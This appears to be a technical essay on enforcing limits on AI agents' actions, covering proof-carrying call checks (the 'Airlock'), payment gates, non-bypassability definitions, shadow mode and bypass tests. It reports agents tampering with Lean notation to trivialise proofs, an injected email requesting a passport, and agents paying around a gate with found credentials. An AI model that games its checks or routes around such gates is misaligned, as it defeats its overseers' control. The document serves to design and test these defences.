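The Airlock has to form the statement itself, because an agent could otherwise choose one that is easy to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents tampered with the notation in a Lean submission system, so that what they had to prove became trivial.

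In the paper's sample session, the agent has a reason to cheat because Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission. The agent tries to book the Belvedere, which has no rating yet, and the checker rejects its proof. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock has recorded the first answer. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the checker rejects that call too. The booking and the passport call both fail because the agent would have to prove something false, not because the Airlock detects the commission or the trick in the email.

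#### The statement the agent has to prove

Let a state s be the contents of the records that matter to the contract, such as the money committed so far, who has received the passport, and the hotel ratings. C(s) means that s satisfies every clause of the contract. Each tool has a model D of its possible effects, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, started in state s, may pass through state s′. The model has to include states partway through the call and changes that other people make during it, such as a hotel's cancellation.

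The agent sees only part of the state, its view v. For a call with input i, it has to prove this:

```
For every active state s that matches the view v and satisfies C(s):
  (1) D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
  (2) C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).
```

"Active" means that the contract has started and not yet closed. Part 2 requires that nothing the call might do breaks a clause. If the model leaves out some situation, there is no s′ to check there, so part 2 alone would be vacuously true and allow any call. Part 1 prevents this. Ciliberto and colleagues also use part 1 to control the agency's fee. The model of the tool that pays the fee covers only states in which the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, so the agent can't prove part 1 if it claims the fee too early.

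For a booking, the statement can be simple arithmetic. If the agent has already committed b euros and wants to commit q more, it has to prove that b + q ≤ 2,000.

Finding a proof takes time, and the state may change before the agent finishes. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock runs control steps that wait, correct the state or close the contract. The agent specifies how many control steps its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every state those steps could reach. The proof expires if more steps than that run, or as soon as another of the agent's calls has run. This accounts for changes between check and use, provided the models describe them.

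### Why the contract holds at every instant

Under four assumptions, the paper's first theorem guarantees that every clause holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes. Let E(i, s, s′) mean that a call can actually pass through s′, whether or not the model includes that possibility.

- *Sound checking*: if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true.
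- *Coverage*: the model includes everything that can really happen, so E(i, s, s′) implies D(i, s, s′) wherever part 1 holds. The model may also include things that never happen. That makes some proofs impossible, but it doesn't make any call unsafe.
- *Safe start and control*: a control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C. From then on, control steps that begin in such a state pass only through such states.
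- *Execution as specified*: the Airlock runs one operation at a time, reads the state after each, and runs a call only with the exact tool and input that appear in the proven statement.

The third assumption is harder to meet when the state can get worse without any action by the agent. In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs jobs on rented computers within a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost up to 60 euros an hour, and stopping them takes up to half an hour. The contract must then always reserve 30 euros for the shutdown. If the control step waits an hour at a time, it may wait only while the bill is at most 910 euros, because 910 + 60 + 30 = 1,000. At 940 euros it must stop the jobs immediately, which keeps the final bill to at most 970 euros. If it waited another hour first, the bill could reach 1,030 euros.

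The theorem follows by induction over the operations:

1. *The start.* A control step starts the contract. By coverage, the model includes the state that this step really leads to, and by the third assumption, that state satisfies C.
2. *A control step.* Suppose it begins in a state that satisfies C. Every state the model allows during the step satisfies C, and by coverage the real states are among them.
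3. *A tool call.* Suppose it begins in a state that satisfies C. Because the Airlock works as specified, the checker has accepted a proof for exactly this call, and the proof hasn't expired. By sound checking, the proven statement is true. It covers the current state, so every state that the model allows during the call satisfies C. By coverage, so does every real one.
4. *The next operation.* It begins where the last one ended, which is again a state that satisfies C.

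This is a proof by invariant, with C as the invariant. In the four-state model of the payment gate, somebody had to show in advance that each transition preserved C. PC2 requires this in advance only for the control step, and the agent shows that its own calls preserve C, one call at a time.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the family gets its trip, because an agent that finds no proofs books nothing. The Airlock handles this case in the travel contract with a deadline. If the agent hasn't finished in time, a control step closes the contract no later than 30 days after signing and starts the refund of the 300 euros.

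### From the records to the world

So far the theorem concerns only records. A ledger may show 1,900 euros while the hotels have charged 2,100. To connect the two, let w be the situation in the world, including what the hotels have really charged. Let ρ(w, s) mean that the records s are a true description of w. The description doesn't have to be exact: "at most 2,000 euros charged" is true of a trip that cost 1,870. Let Safe(w) be the protection that the family wants. Two more assumptions are necessary:

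- *Fidelity*: the records are a true description when the contract starts, and they remain one throughout every operation. If ρ(w, s) holds before an operation, and the operation can lead to w′ and s′, then ρ(w′, s′) holds as well.
- *Adequacy*: if true records satisfy the contract, the family has the protection it wants. In symbols, ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply Safe(w).

At every instant, the records satisfy C by the first theorem and are true by fidelity. Adequacy then implies that Safe(w) holds at every instant, which proves the second theorem.

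Fidelity depends on what a record means. If a hotel confirms a booking on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, the record "the hotel confirmed the booking on Monday" is still true, but "the hotel is holding a room" is not. A digital signature can show that the confirmation came from the booking service, but not that the hotel will honour it. If the contract relies on the room still being held, somebody has to ensure that hotels keep confirmed rooms until a stated date.

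The forged invoice is a failure of adequacy. Suppose the company's clause is "every payment has the officer's signature", and the protection it wants is "we pay only for goods we received". The record of the signature is true and the clause holds, but the company has paid for goods it never received. It could add a clause that requires a delivery record, but the protection would then depend on the fidelity of that record, and therefore on whoever enters deliveries at the warehouse.

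#### A payment ledger

Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment system for which both assumptions follow from simple conditions. The agent pays through a provider that issues payment instructions with a spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. The Airlock keeps a ledger and never deletes or lowers an entry. To pay a hotel up to 900 euros, it writes an entry for 900 euros with a new identifier before asking the provider for an instruction with that limit. If the Airlock has to repeat a request, it uses the same identifier as an idempotency key.

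For each identifier j, let r be the amount reserved in the ledger, u the limit that the provider has issued, and a the amount charged so far. The ledger is a true description if, for every j,

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

The first inequality holds if the provider keeps all charges, including fees, within the limit. The second holds because the Airlock writes the entry before it requests the instruction. Adding up the entries shows that the total charged is at most the total reserved, which the contract keeps at or below 2,000 euros. The hotels therefore can't charge more than that.

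Here is how a trip might go:

| Event | Reserved | Limits issued | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Airlock writes an entry of 900 euros for night 1 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| The provider issues the instruction | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| The first hotel charges 820 | 900 | 900 | 820 |
| Night 2, limit 500: the provider issues the instruction, but its reply gets lost | 1,400 | 1,400 | 820 |
| The second hotel charges 460 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,280 |
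| Night 3, limit 600: the provider issues the instruction | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,280 |
| The third hotel charges 590 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,870 |

The lost reply does no harm because the ledger already includes the 500 euros. If the Airlock recorded payments only when a receipt arrived, the ledger would show just 820 euros. The agent could then prove that another 1,180 euros fit the budget, and the hotels could charge 820 + 500 + 1,180 = 2,500 euros.

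The caution can block reservations that would stay within the budget. If the agent had wanted a hotel with a limit of 700 euros for night 3, the total charge would have been at most 1,280 + 700 = 1,980 euros, which is within the budget. But 1,400 + 700 is 2,100, so the agent couldn't have proved that the reservation was allowed.

Hotels may still send charges after the contract closes, but the reserved amounts already cover them, as long as nobody can issue new instructions on the account and the provider keeps respecting the limits.

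#### Breaking one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table breaks one assumption, and each failure breaks the guarantee.

| Assumption that fails | What happens | Does the ledger satisfy the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The ledger stands at 1,400 euros. Because of a bug, the checker accepts a "proof" that another 700 euros fit the budget, so the total becomes 2,100. | no |
| Coverage | The ledger stands at 1,400 euros, and the agent proves that it can add 500. The model allows one new entry per call, but after a lost reply the payment program writes a second one with a new identifier. The total becomes 2,400. | no |
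| Safe start and control | The control step starts the contract with the ledger of an earlier trip, which already contains 2,100 euros. | no |
| Execution as specified | The ledger stands at 900 euros. The agent sends two requests for 700 euros, each with a correct proof based on that total. The Airlock runs both, and the total becomes 2,300. | no |
| Fidelity | The ledger stands at 2,000 euros, and the hotels charge all of it. The provider adds fees of 30 euros that nobody recorded, so the family pays 2,030. | yes |
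| Adequacy | The clause counts only hotels. The ledger correctly lists 1,950 euros for hotels and 100 euros for the visa, so the family pays 2,050. | yes |

An auditor who compared the ledger with the clause would notice the first four failures but miss the last two. The auditor would need the provider's statement to find the fees, and would find the uncounted visa only if somebody asked the family what the budget was supposed to cover.

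The unrecorded fee is easy to account for if its maximum is known. When a provider may exceed a spending limit by some tolerance, the Airlock must reserve the limit plus the tolerance. If each payment can cost up to 10 euros extra, a booking with a limit of 900 euros needs an entry of 910 euros.

### Why isolation extends the result to every agent

The coverage and fidelity assumptions concern everything that can happen while a tool runs. If the agent can also act outside the Airlock, that includes whatever the agent does there, so someone would have to establish both assumptions again for each new agent, which requires predicting what that agent might do.

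PC2 avoids this with a seventh assumption, isolation. The agent may affect the outside world and the records only through calls that the Airlock carries out. A tool receives input from the agent only when the call begins. While the tool runs, nothing the agent is computing may affect what happens next.

Ciliberto and colleagues use the isolation assumption to compare runs in which the agent is active with reference runs, in which a tool operates while none of the agent's processes are running. In a reference run, other people, outside services and the clock continue as usual. If all the agent's steps during a tool call are deleted from an active run, the result is a possible reference run with the same effects, because under isolation those steps didn't change the world, the records or the tool. Anything that can happen during a call with the agent active can therefore also happen without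 it. If the tool's developers establish coverage and fidelity for the reference runs, both hold for every agent, so the family doesn't need to know which model the agency uses.

Without isolation, an agent's actions outside the Airlock can make one of the other assumptions fail. Suppose the ledger stands at 1,900 euros and the hotels have charged all of it. The agent finds the number of the family's credit card in an email and pays another hotel 300 euros directly, while the Airlock is in a control step. The family has now paid 2,200 euros. What fails depends on what happens to the records:

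- If the ledger still shows 1,900 euros, it is no longer a true description, so fidelity fails.
- If the ledger changes to 2,200 euros, it is true but breaks the clause. Either the model of the control step left out this change, and coverage fails, or the model included it, and control wasn't safe.
- If the ledger still satisfies the clause and somehow still counts as a true description, adequacy fails.

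If the agent can overspend at any time, adding everything it might do on its own to the models won't rescue coverage. Every model would then contain a state that breaks the budget, so the agent couldn't prove that any call is safe. The control step has the same problem unless it can somehow remain safe, and even then the Airlock would refuse every booking. A larger model also can't help in the first case, where the world changes and the ledger doesn't.

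Isolation is sufficient but not necessary. The agent could keep direct access to a service if the models covered everything it could do there and none of those actions could break the protection. Isolation also restricts only the agent, so if an employee of the travel agency has the provider's password, the ledger can still become false. The Airlock must therefore be the only holder of the payment account's credentials.

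If the agent's AI model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sees. The travel contract hides the passport's contents from the agent, so they can't reach that company this way.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Ciliberto and colleagues also wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean and published them with a list matching them to the paper's results. The published proofs make each result's assumptions explicit. Proofs like these can rule out a gap in the induction, such as a forgotten case, but they can't show that the assumptions are true of a particular Airlock, payment provider or hotel.

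As with Cedar, the running program may also differ from the one in the proofs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes this problem in FlashProve, a system that proves which AI model produced a given reply. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code, and its developers don't promise that the three agree. People have to read the Lean statements to find out whether they do.

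For the assumptions that remain, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties write down how they will deal with each one. With the payment ledger, they could use all four of the methods in the paper:

- *Proof*: a programmer proves that the payment program always writes the entry before it contacts the provider.
- *Responsibility*: the provider undertakes to keep all charges within the limits and is liable if it doesn't.
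- *Mitigation*: somebody compares the ledger with the provider's statements every day.
- *Accepted risk*: the family accepts that the contract may have left out something it cares about.

Only the first of these is a mathematical guarantee, and liability can only compensate the family after an overcharge.

### Proofs per action or a fixed policy

A fixed policy, like the Cedar rules for payments, alone determines whether a call is allowed. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that proofs for individual calls give the agent more freedom. For example, a policy could keep the cost of a three-night hotel stay within 2,000 euros by capping each night at 600. It would refuse a first night at 900 euros, even if the other two cost 500 each and the total was only 1,900. Under PC2, the agent can prove that each of these bookings fits the budget.

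They also prove that, if the agent finds the proofs, PC2 can allow every call that a safe policy deciding from the same view would allow. A policy is safe here if it never allows a call that could break the contract according to the tool models. Every call it allows therefore satisfies the statement that PC2 would require the agent to prove. For some contracts, no algorithm can decide in every case whether that statement is true. A fixed policy for such a contract has to refuse some safe calls, whereas PC2 only has to check the proofs it receives.

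The example explains how PC2 works, but it doesn't show that anyone needs PC2, because the limit of 600 euros per night is a weak baseline. A gate that keeps a running total, like the one for the monthly spending limit, would also accept 900, 500 and 500 euros. Its rule is b + q ≤ 2,000, the same condition the agent has to prove under PC2. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed policy can enforce the exact condition if somebody has derived it and an algorithm can decide it. This applies to all three clauses of the travel contract, which require the gate to add two numbers, look up a recipient and look up a rating.

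For clauses like these, a fixed rule is safer. Someone can prove once that the rule never allows a call that breaks the contract, and the gate then only has to evaluate the rule. Under PC2, a possibly hostile agent submits a new proof with every call, so a soundness bug like those in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026 could let the agent spend money. Requiring several checkers to accept each proof reduces this risk, but a fixed rule that only compares two numbers avoids it.

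Fixed policies are also becoming easier to check. Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* reports on a tool that Google announced in August 2026 for rules in its Common Expression Language, which many cloud systems use for authorisation. The tool uses a solver to check a rule for all possible inputs instead of a few test cases. In one example, a technician assumes that every network request uses a port number either up to 80 or above 1,024. Checking all the numbers would reveal exceptions such as 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. This kind of check shows which requests a rule allows, but showing that those requests are safe also requires a model of what they do, as in PC2.

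Proofs for individual calls are more useful when nobody can write a good rule in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a crash is easy to classify as unsafe but all the situations in which braking or steering leads to one are hard to list. But a car has very little time to look for a proof, so an agent with hours to plan a complicated change to a company's computer systems would be a better candidate.

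#### Writing the contract

Proving that a system is safe requires precise clauses and models of the tools, whether the gate uses a fixed policy or PC2. PC2 saves the work of writing a separate policy and proving it safe, but the agent has to find a proof for every call.

Neither approach helps if the clauses are wrong. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match, and the agent could satisfy every clause with a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI systems to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy them but nobody would want, though they haven't tested this. The hotel ratings have a similar weakness, because a hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the AI model. The recorded rating would be genuine and the clause would hold, but the family might still hate the hotel.

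Reuse can reduce the work. The ledger, for instance, could become a module with its own tools, models and proofs, which other contracts could use with different budgets. When a contract combines two modules, somebody has to check that neither interferes with what the other relies on. A hotel may charge an earlier payment while the agent is making a new booking, so the payment module's model has to allow for charges that arrive during a booking.

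#### Finding the proofs

AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to verify the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal, and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI model to produce a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean said the next day that its checker had accepted the proof.

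Both were large projects, and they don't show how quickly an agent can prove that its next call is safe. Under PC2, an agent can't use a proof that arrives after the permitted number of control steps. Many proofs will be as easy as 900 + 500 ≤ 2,000, but Ciliberto and colleagues don't measure how often agents find the harder ones in time or how much computation the search takes. They recommend that a future evaluation count completed tasks as well as violations, because a gate that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

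The 900-euro transfer needs only a fixed rule. The company would still need fidelity and adequacy, because a fixed rule, like a proof, can't detect a hidden bank fee or a false delivery record.

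## The gap between the stated and the enforced guarantee

Suppose a vendor advertises its payment gate with the sentence "no payment leaves the account without a finance officer's approval". A customer could take this to mean any of three things:

- *The specification claim*: the design requires every payment to pass the gate with a valid approval.
- *The program claim*: the gate's code does what the design requires.
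- *The installation claim*: in the customer's own company, no path to a debit avoids the gate.

To protect the 900 euros, the customer needs both the program claim and the installation claim to be true. The vendor can support the program claim with proofs and tests before it sells any gates, but the installation claim depends on the customer's bank logins, old scripts and administrators, most of which the vendor has never seen.

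Any one of the three claims can fail while the others hold. If an employee sets up a nightly batch that pays whatever is in the invoice folder, the specification stays the same and the gate still passes all its tests, but the installation claim is now false. If a programmer introduces a bug into the signature check, the program claim becomes false, even if every payment still goes through the gate.

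### Semantic requirements and deployment properties

EBL-Core, Wu and colleagues' specification for turning an approved action into a one-time grant, distinguishes semantic requirements from deployment properties. Semantic requirements govern the gate's decisions and grants, such as "A grant covers one exact payment." Deployment properties are facts about a particular installation, such as "Nobody can use the bank connection without a grant."

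They list several deployment properties that the specification can't establish. For the payment gate, these would be:

- Every path to a debit passes the gate.
- The program that issues grants does so correctly.
- The gate uses up the grant and makes the payment in one indivisible step.
- The payment program carries out exactly the payment that the officer approved.
- Nobody can tamper with the trusted parts.
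- The agent has no other source of authority to pay.

A gate could therefore follow EBL-Core in every decision while the agent has a password for the bank's web portal. EBL-Core also lets a company run several stages, such as the decision and the issuing of the grant, in a single service. Two companies can therefore both conform even if an intruder has to break into one service at the first and three at the second.

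Wu and colleagues also point out that a valid "allow" decision doesn't show that the action depended on it. Suppose the gate approves a payment at 10:00 and the bank debits the account at 10:01. This would happen whether the gate controlled the payment or the payment program ignored the gate and paid everything. More approved payments can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to check whether the bank made a payment that the gate refused.

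### What "non-bypassable" means in Faramesh

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate of the same name for agents' actions and makes a claim that sounds much stronger, that the gate's boundary is "non-bypassable by construction". The gate puts each request into a canonical form A and evaluates it against the company's rules P and the current state S. The decision B(A, P, S) is PERMIT, DENY or DEFER. DEFER makes the action wait, for example until a person approves it.

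Fatmi defines non-bypassability like this, where Exec(A) means that the action takes effect:

Exec(A) ⇒ B(A, P, S) has been evaluated

This condition requires the gate to make a decision, but not to approve the action. If the gate denies a payment and the bank makes it anyway, the condition still holds.

Other parts of the paper are stricter. One states that an action executes if and only if the decision is PERMIT. An appendix requires an earlier, valid record with the decision PERMIT for the same action. The table applies all three conditions to four short runs.

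| Run | The gate made a decision | Executed if and only if permitted | Earlier PERMIT record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate permits the payment, and the bank makes it. | holds | holds | holds |
| The gate denies the payment, and the bank makes it anyway. | holds | broken | broken |
| The agent pays an unsigned invoice through the web portal, and the gate never sees the request. | broken | broken | broken |
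| The gate permits the payment, but the bank rejects the account number. | holds | broken | holds |

The "if and only if" version is too strong, because no gate can make the bank accept an account number. The best version is in the appendix, and it resembles the earlier formal requirement that a matching signature precede each payment. On its own it would allow two payments from one record, but Fatmi adds a separate rule that marks a single-use action as consumed.

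#### What the definition establishes

Fatmi calls any path that avoids the gate "non-conformant", so it is true by definition that nobody can bypass a conforming installation. An operator still has to find out whether their own installation conforms. If someone discovers a bypass, it will show that the installation didn't conform, but it won't refute the claim about conforming installations.

The paper acknowledges this dependence in its placement lemma, which states that non-bypassability holds if and only if the gate is on the path of every action with an outside effect. Fatmi classifies a misplaced gate as a deployment mistake, not a fault in the architecture. The argument against bypass also assumes that the programs that carry out actions obey the gate and can't be reached except through it. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, but the customer has to establish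 them, and they amount to the installation claim.

The definition is still useful as an acceptance standard. A company could write it into a contract and reject any installation in which the nightly batch can pay an unsigned invoice, but only if it has found the nightly batch.

Fatmi also allows the gate to be placed in several locations, including inside the agent's own program, and argues that the authorisation semantics are the same in all of them. That is correct for the decisions, since the same rules give the same answers wherever the gate runs, but the placements are not necessarily equally hard to bypass. An agent that can run code in the gate's process may be able to alter or skip the gate, and Fatmi notes that placing the gate inside the agent's program assumes the integrity of the host.

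#### What the bypass tests establish

Fatmi tested Faramesh on a single computer with a program that carries out an action only if the request includes a signed decision from the gate. None of the 10,000 requests sent directly to the tool succeeded, nor did any of the 10,000 sent through a different software library or the 10,000 sent with a permission issued for another action.

These results support the program claim for a receiving program that checks signed decisions. A company can't learn from them whether its bank's web portal performs such a check. The large numbers add little support, since the receiving program applies a fixed check.

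One of the reported figures is hard to interpret. Fatmi defines coverage as

1 − (executions without a valid signed decision) / (all attempts)

If no bypass attempt succeeded, coverage should be exactly 1. The paper gives 0.9987 with bypass attempts and 0.9993 without them. Taken literally, these figures mean that 13 and 7 of every 10,000 attempts, respectively, went through without a valid decision. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately faulty test requests, so the calculation probably counts blocked attempts as executions. A customer who saw only 0.9993 couldn't tell whether the gate had failed seven times in every 10,000 attempts or never.

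### Observation-only deployment

A company that installs a new gate may worry that it will refuse legitimate payments, so it can at first run the gate in observation-only mode, also called shadow mode. The gate decides on each request and records the decision, but the payment program pays regardless.

The gate's log can look exactly the same in both modes:

| Request | Gate's log in either mode | Bank, if the gate enforces | Bank, if the gate only observes |
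|---|---|---|---|
| Signed payment | permit | debit | debit |
| Unsigned payment | deny | no debit | debit |

An auditor who reads only the log will find an orderly list of refusals, some of which the bank may have paid.

Faramesh has a shadow mode, and Fatmi writes that no mode permits execution without an explicit authorisation decision. In shadow mode, an action still executes when that decision is DENY. The installation then meets the condition that the gate made a decision, but violates the two stricter conditions. A vendor could truthfully say that an observation-only gate meets the published definition of non-bypassability, even though it blocks nothing.

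Observation is still useful preparation. According to *ZeroGate*, it can reveal tools that nobody has connected to the gate, requests that the gate misreads, and rules that get in people's way. It can't show that the gate prevents anything. Before a company claims enforcement, *ZeroGate* recommends testing the installation itself. For the payment agent, the tests could use a transfer of one euro to another account that the company owns:

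1. *Go around the gate.* From the agent's own environment, with the agent's real credentials, try to make the transfer at the bank directly. The bank should refuse.
2. *Stop the gate.* Switch it off and request the transfer in the usual way. No money should move.
3. *Try the other programs.* Check that background jobs and other workers can't make the transfer either.

If the gate only observes payments, stopping it will probably reveal this at once, because payments will continue. The company should leave the gate off long enough to also expose fallbacks hidden in the code that repeats failed requests, which *ZeroGate* warns about. A payment program might ask the gate five times, get no answer, and then pay. A ten-second outage could end before the fifth attempt, so the test would not reveal the fallback. *ZeroGate* accepts that a company may need an emergency route, but that route should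 have its own authorisation, a stated scope and a record of every use.

A gate may also enforce its decisions for some tools and only observe calls to others. *ZeroGate* therefore recommends labelling the connections where the gate only observes, and not counting uncovered routes in any enforcement figure.

The ZeroGate team proposes these tests for future customers and doesn't report having run them on a deployed product. Its research version would not withstand a dishonest operator. The program that sends the uploads holds the storage service's access token and also supplies the receipt reference that the service checks. The service doesn't independently verify that the gate recorded the admission. The experiments therefore support a program claim, but the team explicitly disclaims the installation claim against a hostile token holder.

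### How much each kind of evidence supports

The table ranks five kinds of evidence for a prevention guarantee, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | what the gate is supposed to do | any difference between the description and the installed system |
| The gate's own log | which decisions the gate made | payments that never reached the gate or that went out despite a refusal |
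| Independent records, such as the bank's statement | which debits happened | paths that nobody has used yet |
| Adversarial tests on the installation | whether particular attempts to get around the gate succeed | attempts the testers didn't think of, and later changes |
| A proof with listed assumptions | that no run of the modelled system breaks the guarantee | an installation in which one of the assumptions is false |

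Signed documentation can be wrong, because a signature shows only that the issuer signed it. Each of *ZeroGate*'s signed passes labels the gate's receipt store "local_append_only_buffer", which suggests that nobody can change old entries. But the label comes from a general template, and the research version keeps its receipts in an SQLite database, which an administrator could alter. Correcting the label in an issued pass would invalidate the signature.

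A gate's own log gives better evidence, because it records what happened in this installation. Faramesh links each record to the previous one with a hash, so an auditor can detect if someone later changes, removes or reorders records. But the log contains only decisions, and Fatmi notes that it can't show whether other systems complied with them. The log alone also can't measure the gate's coverage. It leaves out payments that went around the gate, so if a company divides the number of payments the gate checked by the number in the log, the result will always be 100%.

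The company therefore needs a list of payments from somewhere else, as the guardscope researchers had with their separate sensor in the kernel. The bank's statement is such a list. Suppose the gate's log shows 4,170 payment commands for September and the statement shows 4,168 debits. The totals differ by only two, which might look like a pair of rejected payments. Now the company matches them one by one, by payment number:

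| | Number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Command and matching debit | 4,165 | the ordinary case |
| Command without a debit | 5 | the bank rejected the payment or hasn't made it yet |
| Debit without a command | 3 | the money left by a path that avoids the gate |

The three debits without a command may be breaches of the guarantee, and comparing the totals would have hidden them. The company must also match each debit to a valid signature, because the gate may have let a payment through by mistake.

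The ZeroGate team compared its uploaded files with the approvals, starting from the successful uploads, so the match shows only that approved actions had the right effects. Looking for a bypass would mean starting from the stored files and checking that each has an approval. For refused requests, *ZeroGate* reports only that the team found no record of the upload at its own service, which is weaker than finding no file in the storage behind it.

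Even a complete match between the bank's statement and the signatures covers only past activity, so it can't reveal a portal password that the agent has never used. An adversarial test may find such a path before the agent uses it, as the SpecHarness tests did, but the test has to run in the real installation with the agent's real access.

A proof ranks highest because it is the only one of the five that can justify the word "cannot" for all runs and all agents. But it depends on assumptions, like the seven behind the PC2 theorem, so the company still needs tests and records to check whether they hold for its installation. The customer can't check assumptions that the proof doesn't list. Lower-ranked evidence can also show that the guarantee is false despite the proof. If the bank's statement shows one unsigned debit, the guarantee was false for that installation, and the proof can at most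 help to find the assumption that failed.

*ZeroGate* similarly suggests that companies deciding whether to switch on a gate should list the paths that can actually cause effects and compare the gate's records with those at the destination. One unexplained bypass is enough to stop the launch until somebody investigates it.

### A bounded claim about the payment agent

The sentence "Our AI agent cannot move money without human approval" does not specify which money, whose approval, or what the agent would have to be unable to do. The table shows a rewritten version for a company that has routed the nightly batch through the gate and closed the other ways into the account.

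| Part of the claim | Wording for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Effect | The bank debits the company's main account, by any amount. The bank's own fees are excluded. |
| Authorisation rule | A finance officer on the company's list has signed this payee, amount and payment number. When the gate sends the command, the signature is at most three hours old, she hasn't withdrawn it, and no earlier payment has used it. |
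| Paths | Payments from the transfer tool and the nightly batch pass the gate. The company has cancelled the portal login, the company card and all permissions for suppliers to collect money. |
| Excluded powers | The agent can't use the officer's signing device, install software on the gate or change the list of officers. |
| Trusted base | The gate's program and computer, the officer and her device, the two administrators who can update the gate, and the bank. |
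| Evidence | The bank's list of accepted credentials, the three tests with a one-euro transfer, and a match of every debit in September with a signature. |
| Date | 1 October 2026. The claim lapses when the company changes the gate, the agent's tools or the ways into the account. |

"Excluded powers" are abilities that would defeat the guarantee, and the claim assumes the agent lacks them. The claim does not cover an agent with access to the gate's update system, so a reader can ask the company how it knows that this agent has no such access.

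The authorisation rule applies when the gate sends the command, the last moment the gate controls. A payment that an officer signed because of a forged invoice still satisfies the guarantee.

The installation claim needs a date because it can become false without any change to the gate. If a colleague orders a new company card on 2 October, the tests from the day before no longer cover every path. The company should then test the card or state that the claim excludes it.

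### Whether the conditions leave anything to claim

Some conditions reduce a guarantee to the claim that the gate works except when it fails. For example, "No payment avoids the gate, provided that no path avoids the gate" is an empty promise. Fatmi's placement lemma comes close to this, since its condition is equivalent to its conclusion. The condition "provided that all components function correctly" is no better, because nobody can check it until something has gone wrong.

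Someone can check the conditions in the table without waiting for a theft. For example, the bank can list the credentials it accepts for the account, and an administrator can look up who may install software on the gate. If all the conditions hold, the agent can't pay without a signature, which isn't obvious from any one of them alone.

The table also contains no condition about the agent's judgement. With the gate, the company has to keep track of a few credentials and administrators, which companies already know how to do, rather than predict how a model will react to every invoice a fraudster might write.

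The objection is partly right, because a long list of conditions does weaken a claim. If a company relies on ten conditions and estimates that each has a 3% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. But leaving the conditions out of the claim doesn't reduce this risk. "Our AI agent cannot move money without human approval" depends on the same ten conditions, and a customer who reads it doesn't know which ones to check.
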